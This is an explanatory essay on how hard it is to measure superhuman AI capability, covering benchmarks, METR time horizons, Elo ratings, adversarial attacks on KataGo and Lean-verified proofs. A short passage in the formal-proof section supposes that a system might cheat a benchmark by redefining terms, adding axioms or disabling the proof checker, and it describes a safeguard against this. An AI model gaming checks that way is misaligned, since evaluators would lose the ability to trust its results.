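One reply is that such machines are rigged and nobody would choose them. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a change of machine could alter rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily machines imitate one another, and found that his equations had no solution. Another proposal is to require a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard one, but as *Nonparametric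 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement may also exclude little, because a rigged machine that keeps AIXI obedient as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more. AIXI stays stuck because it explores too little, and more exploration can overcome a bad starting belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still acknowledges the problem and recommends this remedy, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credence and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that full exploration requires actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the formal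 standard by falling into a trap and then behaving optimally inside it. Even if better exploration improves the agent, the ranking of agents still depends on the choice of machine as much as before.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now accept that the choice may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. In effect, the data would then determine the weights, but someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

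These theorems show that the formula alone does not determine a ranking, but not that rankings differ much between sensible reference machines. Under most of them, a person would probably rank above a pocket calculator. The choice of machine matters more when comparing two systems of similar breadth with different strengths.

### Strange intelligence

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the common picture of AI progress as a line from narrow systems, through human-level ones, to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices.

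In one thought experiment, a researcher divides all cognitive work into types of task, weights each type by importance, measures a system on all of them and combines the results. One such model might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally plausible, would give a very different figure. Even the list of tasks is open to dispute. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is unclear whether it belongs in the same quantity as solving word puzzles. Leaving it out would exclude much of what human brains do.

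This might not matter if one underlying ability drove performance in everything. IQ tests may measure such an ability in people, but skills that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. Some language models beat the average person on IQ tests, but this does not establish that they have a general ability to cope with the world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns that people rarely show. They think the standard categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence should be abandoned. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ.

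That last claim is a forecast and needs separate support. The argument about weights shows that mixed profiles are hard to rank, but it gives no reason to think profiles will stay mixed. A machine with a very different architecture might still overtake people at one task after another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence presupposes a scale on which to measure it. This is a fair objection to many graphs of an intelligence explosion, but Good's argument requires only that machines can be ranked by how well they design other machines. A machine could get better at design while remaining very bad at other tasks, such as folding laundry. But design itself takes many skills, and the one that improves most slowly could stall an explosion.

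Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not one number. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far outclass chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between machines and humans. They also repeat Yudkowsky's earlier point that a limit on intelligence need not be low.

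Humans are far ahead of chimpanzees in a way that matters to both species, though not at everything. A chimpanzee may well be better than most people at finding fruit in a forest, but people can clear the forest or protect it, and chimpanzees have no comparable influence over people. The comparison therefore does not rest only on tasks that humans happen to value. It suggests that the lack of a single scale would not prevent something from being as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, though it does not show that anything is.

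### Dominance

Some systems can be compared without choosing weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. It then gets the higher total under any weights, provided every task has some weight. If each system is better than the other at some task, which one gets the higher total depends on the weights.

For example, the learner is better with the buttons and the specialist is better at the board game, so neither dominates, and which one ranks as more intelligent could depend on the choice of reference machine. Likewise, neither a jagged AI system nor a person dominates the other if the system is better at proving theorems but worse at planning its actions. Calling either of them more intelligent overall requires a judgement about how much theorems and plans matter. But if the learner's reward at the board game rose to 1.0, it would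 dominate the specialist and rank higher whichever reference machine was used.

Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring dominance, because the system must be clearly better than all humans, or already optimal, in each domain. Google DeepMind's threshold is looser and requires superiority at virtually all tasks of human interest. The word "virtually" sensibly keeps one odd weakness from disqualifying a system, but someone then has to decide which weaknesses are minor, which is another judgement about how to weight different tasks.

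Dominance also depends on a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. They take a point at which two agents would act differently and construct an environment that leads to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever for one choice and nothing for the other. So not even AIXI dominates an agent that does nothing, because some environment rewards doing nothing. Hardly anyone cares about success in such an environment, which is a good reason to restrict the list to tasks people care about. Genewein and colleagues consider this restriction but note that a strict version would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

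How finely the list divides tasks matters too. A program may be better than every human at a board game overall but worse than a beginner in certain positions.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

This has happened in Go, where two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Go players should be easy to rank, because every game has a winner and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

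KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program, or adversary, instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's responses, but it could not inspect the network's internal workings. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

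The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained the adversary again. This time it exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and let the ring be surrounded. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late.

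This cyclic attack won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to surpass the best humans, the attacking program won 72 per cent. Training that program took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

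The adversary is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No single scale can represent this circle, and neither can ratings such as Elo, which infer one number per player from wins and losses. Earlier work had suggested that such circles should be rare among very strong players, because games like Go become more orderly as players improve. KataGo trained mostly against copies of itself, which evidently never exposed this weakness.

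Could better training close the gap? Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained one won 65 per cent of games against the version from December 2023. Another won 56 per cent against a version from May 2024, even with KataGo using sixteen times as much search. A further adversary won 91 per cent against the December version at a lower, though still superhuman, level of search. Its trick was new and had nothing to do with rings: it got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.
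- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the last one still won 42 per cent of games at a very high level of search. A new adversary won 81 per cent at a lower level, after training with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power.
- They also built a professional-level program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. Cyclic attacks beat it too.

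With the defences, attacks won less often at high levels of search, and some took more computing power to find. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, and people found these variations no harder to defend against than the original. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation. Later versions of KataGo may do better.

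Whether KataGo is above the human level at Go therefore depends on the opponent. It is far above that level against people who play normally, but against someone who knows the trick it may play worse than a competent amateur. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not treat such a failure as proof of low intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to a mind immune to them. The conditions also favour the attacker, because KataGo cannot learn from its defeats during the experiment, while a human professional who lost to the ring would probably watch for it in the next game. But nobody has been able to train a program against a fixed copy of a human champion, so it is unknown how many such weaknesses the best human players have.

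## Why ordinary tests stop working above human level

Even when people agree on a scale for some ability, ordinary tests get worse at placing systems on it as the systems get stronger. A test can have too few hard questions. Its answer key can be wrong, or can record the opinions of people less capable than the system being tested. There may be no human result to compare with, and some scores only rank systems against one another, with no humans included. One test can have several of these faults, but they have different remedies.

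### Running out of hard questions

If everyone in a class gets full marks on a spelling test, the teacher can't tell who spells best. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test can't separate strong candidates because they all score near the maximum.

Item response theory, a statistical model that exam designers often use, shows how bad the problem gets. It places candidates and questions on one scale and gives the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly:

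P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. With a = 1, half a unit more ability raises that chance from 50 to 62 per cent. For a candidate who already gets such a question right 99 per cent of the time, the same half unit raises the chance to 99.4 per cent, which an examiner would hardly notice.

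In statistics, a question's information is a measure of how much it reveals about ability. In this model, it equals a² × P × (1 − P). With a = 1, the information is 0.25 for a question the candidate gets right half the time and 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth as much, for one the candidate gets right 99 per cent of the time.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information (a = 1) | Questions needed to match 100 at 50% |
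|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 25,025 |

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions well matched to the candidate's ability give a standard error of 0.2 units, while a hundred questions that the candidate has a 99 per cent chance of answering correctly give one of about 1. If the candidate gets every question right, the ability that best fits the result is infinite, because a perfect score always becomes more likely as ability increases. The examiner can then infer a minimum for the candidate's ability but no maximum.

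Test writers can add harder questions, but item response theory can't rate their difficulty in advance because it estimates difficulty from who answers correctly. A question that nobody has solved might be slightly too hard or impossible. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) makes this objection and adds that tests calibrated on people or on current AI systems either become circular or soon saturate.

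FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how soon a test can stop working. Its top level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. The best score that month was 6.3 per cent, by OpenAI's o4-mini (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, about fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98 per cent, missing one of the 43 problems that Epoch had by then kept in the set.

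GPT-5.4 Pro's FrontierMath results show no sign that OpenAI's access to the problems gave the model an unfair advantage. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has seen many of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of the rest. Epoch AI did not find this difference statistically significant.

Astra's score is impressive, but it sets no upper limit on the model's ability, and a much better successor could gain only one more mark. Nor could full marks show mathematics beyond any human, because the problems came from mathematicians who supplied the answers. (Open problems have no such ceiling: Astra scored 3 per cent on Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 unsolved conjectures.)

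METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, met the same problem with its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and for each system METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

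P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, s is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The formula comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If s is 1, a system with a four-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. The horizon is measured in human time, not the system's working time, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

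METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it solves to locate h. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that the best systems failed. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the wide interval to the model's success on some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

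Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models score near the top of a test. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models fell by less.

METR has since updated its test to include tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The longer tasks allow the test to measure more capable models, but human completion times are hardest to get for long tasks.

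When systems get perfect scores, examiners can still compare their speed or cost. One system might take a minute and another a day. But these comparisons measure something closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence. A system that solves the same problems faster may not be able to solve harder ones.

### Wrong answer keys

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and other experts checked them. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that 7 per cent of the original problems were faulty, and used 10 per cent as a cautious figure. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version came out on 12 June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*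 reports that this version addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems, about four times the cautious figure. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so 38 per cent were faulty.

Errors like these lower the maximum score that correct answers can earn. If the key had rejected the right answer to all nineteen problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 per cent on the original Tier 4, and the missing 38 points would have looked like room for improvement. The real loss was probably smaller, since a strong candidate can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem. But some correct answers did lose marks. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a grading fault that Epoch found in one problem in January 2026. After regrading, GPT-5.2 Pro was among the models with the right answer.

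All the models scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to a summary of Epoch's findings by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy. So even an answer key with many errors could be used to rank the models fairly well, but it gave a poor measure of how much of the test they had mastered. Claims about reaching or passing human level depend on that measure.

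Mathematicians could correct these errors because a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. In many other fields, the answer key records what experts think, and there is nothing else to check it against. A candidate that is better than the experts therefore loses marks whenever it correctly disagrees with them.

### Missing human baselines

METR's time horizon uses hours of human work, a unit that is easy to understand but depends on someone having done the work. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking the task. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that longer tasks more often have guessed times. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and drawn from METR's peers.

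*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain completion times, failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double across successive generations of models, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although none tested for the bias that METR may have introduced by giving its harder tasks to stronger professionals. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, and is probably good enough to show how fast AI is improving. Judging whether a system has passed human experts still depends on the horizons themselves, which are less certain.

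An hour of human work also isn't a constant unit of difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

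Tasks that no human can do make superintelligence hard to measure in human working time, because METR cannot time people completing them, however many professionals it hires. An examiner can record that a system did something nobody else has done, which is strong evidence of superhuman ability at that task, but cannot measure the system's lead over people in hours.

Other tests have a human baseline that is too low for the purpose. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. Its makers tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average.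 That places it well ahead of a typical member of the public at these games. How it compares with the best human players is unknown, because the makers did not recruit them. Counting actions does leave some room to measure better players, who can finish a level in fewer actions until they reach the shortest solution.

That result came from one of two set-ups used to test the same model. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to rely on whatever notes it chose to carry forward, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used tools designed by OpenAI to condense long conversations. It scored 99.9 per cent in this set-up.

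ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A report of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is incomplete without the name of the software around the model. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

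### Scores that only compare candidates

Competitive games need no answer key, and the competition gets harder as the players improve. The usual way to score them is an Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score in a game is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

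The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with the opponent in place of the question. It also has the same weakness, because an opponent 800 points below a player is like a question the player gets right 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose a program plays the best human a hundred times and wins every game. If its chance of winning each game is p, its chance of winning all hundred is p^100, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.970. So at 95 per cent confidence, the program's chance per game is at least 0.970, or odds of about 33 to 1. This puts its Elo rating at least 400 × log₁₀(33), or roughly 607, points above the human's.

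Winning every game of a 100-game match sets no upper bound on a program's lead over its opponent. A program 1,200 Elo points ahead would win them all about 90 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 points ahead would do so almost always, so the result fits both well. A thousand straight wins would raise the minimum likely lead to about 1,000 points, and each further tenfold increase in games would add only another 400.

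A ladder of intermediate players works much better. Imagine ten programs, each 200 points stronger than the one before, with the first 200 points above the human champion. With a hundred decisive games at each step, the standard error of each gap is about 41 points. The ten gaps add up to a 2,000-point lead for the top program over the champion, with a standard error of about 130. A direct match would be far less precise, because the champion would be expected to win only about one game in 100,000.

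But the ladder relies on strength carrying over from one opponent to the next, and it may not. The Go program KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs can beat. The ladder also needs a human on at least one rung. Only the differences between ratings have meaning, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. If machines play only one another, their ratings therefore don't show how far any of them is above people. A large gap in rating also doesn't show how near the leader is to perfect play.

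The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has this limitation across a much wider range of skills. It combines results from many benchmarks, using a model related to item response theory, so that Epoch can compare AI systems that took different tests. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. OpenAI has since released newer models, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*.

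The index is useful for ranking models and tracking their progress. METR used Anthropic's version of it to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That ratio would be the same if Epoch had chosen a different zero and unit for its scale.

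The list doesn't show how far a model is above humans, because it has no entry for the median adult or the best mathematician, and a score of 166 is not a percentage of anything. To add a human entry, Epoch would need a stated group of people to take the same benchmarks under stated conditions. Even then, the gap would describe only performance on those benchmarks, and it would become less precise at the upper end as scores reached the maximum.

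A single index also hides how much a model's rank depends on the weight given to each skill. Astra has a record score of 170 on Epoch's separate index for mathematics, but on the one for software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's overall lead of two points therefore depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

### Manheim's argument

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that people will often fail to notice when AI becomes far better than the best humans, because they use human judgement as the standard. He imagines testing chess programs in 1970 by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, while grandmasters were the better players. By the late 1990s it would have started to break down, because a program would have lost marks for finding a stronger move than the grandmaster expected. Chess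 avoids this problem because programs can play each other, but most kinds of work have no such contest. Games between programs show that they did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

To illustrate his medical example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 hospital patients have early cancer and that expert radiologists find 80 of them from scans, with no false alarms. An AI system finds the same 80 and another 15 that no human can see. If the experts' readings are the answer key, the AI system is marked wrong on those 15, while a system that merely copies the experts gets a perfect score. A year later, the 15 patients develop cancers that doctors can diagnose. These diagnoses show that the first system found 95 of the 100 patients, compared with the experts' 80.

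Manheim accepts that the later diagnoses would settle the matter, but doubts that anyone would go back and check. He thinks treatments are even harder to judge. If a system prescribed a drug that doctors believed was dangerous for the patient, they would refuse to give it and never learn that it would have worked.

But both examples have objective outcomes. In medicine, researchers could run a standard randomised trial, giving each patient either the system's choice of treatment or the doctors' and comparing how many survive. The doctors would not have to understand the system's reasons. An ethics committee might well refuse to allow a treatment that looks reckless, but the trial could begin with cases where doctors disagree, and good results there would be a reason to go further. This would be slow and expensive, and it would miss some of the system's best ideas. So in treatment the argument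 shows that superhuman skill is hard to measure, which is a weaker conclusion than Manheim's, that we would not be able to tell at all.

Accident counts measure the safety of self-driving cars without expert judgement, and Manheim says the cars are already superhumanly safe. He worries that the counts can't distinguish a slightly superhuman driver from a vastly superhuman one, because the cars must keep to speed limits that suit people. The scoring is objective, but this ceiling effect means that a harder test is needed, such as faster driving on a closed track. In mathematics, Manheim expects people to notice superhuman ability, since they can check rigorous proofs of things that no human could prove.

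His argument is strongest where the outcome is a matter of judgement, as with the quality of a philosophical argument, or takes decades to appear, as with the choice of a research programme. Examiners could test only work they can score objectively, but this would give a biased picture of AI. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that machine-scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI systems can do in real work. METR itself found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than scoring it automatically.

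OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On METR's suite, models had been succeeding half the time at much longer tasks since early in the year. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the models differ, but it suggests that a model with a horizon of 16 hours on tidy tasks can have a horizon of only a few hours on messy ones.

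METR's November update included some tasks that only people could judge. In one, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The researchers are probably right about the evaluations, because designing them is their profession and the models still seem to be worse at it. But if they called a much stronger model's evaluation useless, their verdict would not show whether the model had failed or they had missed the point.

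## How a weaker examiner can test a stronger system

An examiner can sometimes check an answer without being able to find it. To find the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand, a person has to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 89, the twenty-fourth prime. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. The gap between finding and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second. A system that produced the right pair would have an ability its examiner lacked, and the examiner could confirm the answer without understanding how the system found it.

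Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. People may search for a proof for decades, but once they have one, others can check it line by line, and a computer can do so if the proof is detailed enough. An examiner can use this difference by setting problems that nobody has solved, or building problems backwards from answers that only the examiner knows. When neither is possible, the examiner can still look for contradictions in a system's answers.

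### Unsolved problems

Unsolved problems are easiest to mark when they ask for a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, because a program can test any candidate. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss two collections of such problems and find them limited. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and exhibiting an object usually can't settle such a statement. When a problem does ask for an object, that object may not exist, in which case no submission can pass. One of the collections is FrontierMath: Open Problems, and its makers estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems are unsolvable. In July 2026 they removed two problems because the checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

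Formal proofs cover much more of mathematics. A proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, contains enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step against fixed rules. The kernel can therefore certify a proof that no human could follow.

FrontierMath Erdős relies on this. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult, each of which would have earned a human solver a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system receives a conjecture in Lean and must prove it or prove its negation. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

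A capable system might also try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assuming the conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a separate program, Comparator, which checks the submitted statement and all its definitions against a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

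GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Scores this low barely distinguish the models (a floor effect), because a model with an independent 3 per cent chance of solving each problem would still score zero about one time in eight. Astra's two successes were probably not luck, though, because in repeated attempts it solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four.

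Those repeats were part of a less systematic series of runs, some with larger budgets, in which Astra solved five of the problems at least once. The series cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. One of the extra solutions settled what is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting solutions from all sources, and many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

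A verified solution to an open problem shows that a system has done something no person is known to have done, although someone may have solved the problem without this being widely known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. A new solution is also weaker evidence of a system's ability if few people had tried to find one. Many of the first Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and small changes to familiar techniques were enough to solve them. Bloom chose the 68 problems partly to avoid this, but he and Adamczewski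 accept that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a system may find a correct argument but be unable to put it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, which an OpenAI model had disproved in May. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A low score may therefore greatly understate a system's mathematical ability.

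The kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement captures what mathematicians meant. Before Epoch built its benchmark, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formalised Erdős statements, and it settled nine. One of the nine involved the density of a set of numbers, and density has several definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and under a third it remains open. Someone who understands the problem has to decide which definition applies, but this is much easier than solving the problem.

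### Proofs checked in Lean and proofs only claimed

The largest collection of AI-produced mathematics so far is only partly formal. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. One manuscript in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) claims that five colours are too few to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. If the claim is right, it settles one of Bloom's 68 conjectures.

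Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent, or about 156. The other claims are supported by written arguments. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a step that depended on the wrong sign. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that have no Lean version.

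As of 10 October, when Leech and colleagues were writing, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Outsiders have looked closely at a few of the most famous AI-produced proofs, but not at most of the hundreds of others.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a Lean proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who studied the paper were reading an argument that no machine had checked.

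On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another famous problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is logically sound. A committee of five physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The verification was not fully independent, because OpenAI had convened the committee and had not yet released the written proof.

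The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, has had the most open check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Mathlib Initiative, which works on formalising mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. If the report is accurate, people verified in a day a proof that perhaps nobody yet understands.

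These certificates can establish that a theorem is true, but they don't show who found the proof, how much help the system had or how often it fails. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so their proof is evidence of what they can do together. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had earlier accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. The Lean proof is valid whichever account is true, but the accounts imply different things about the model's ability.

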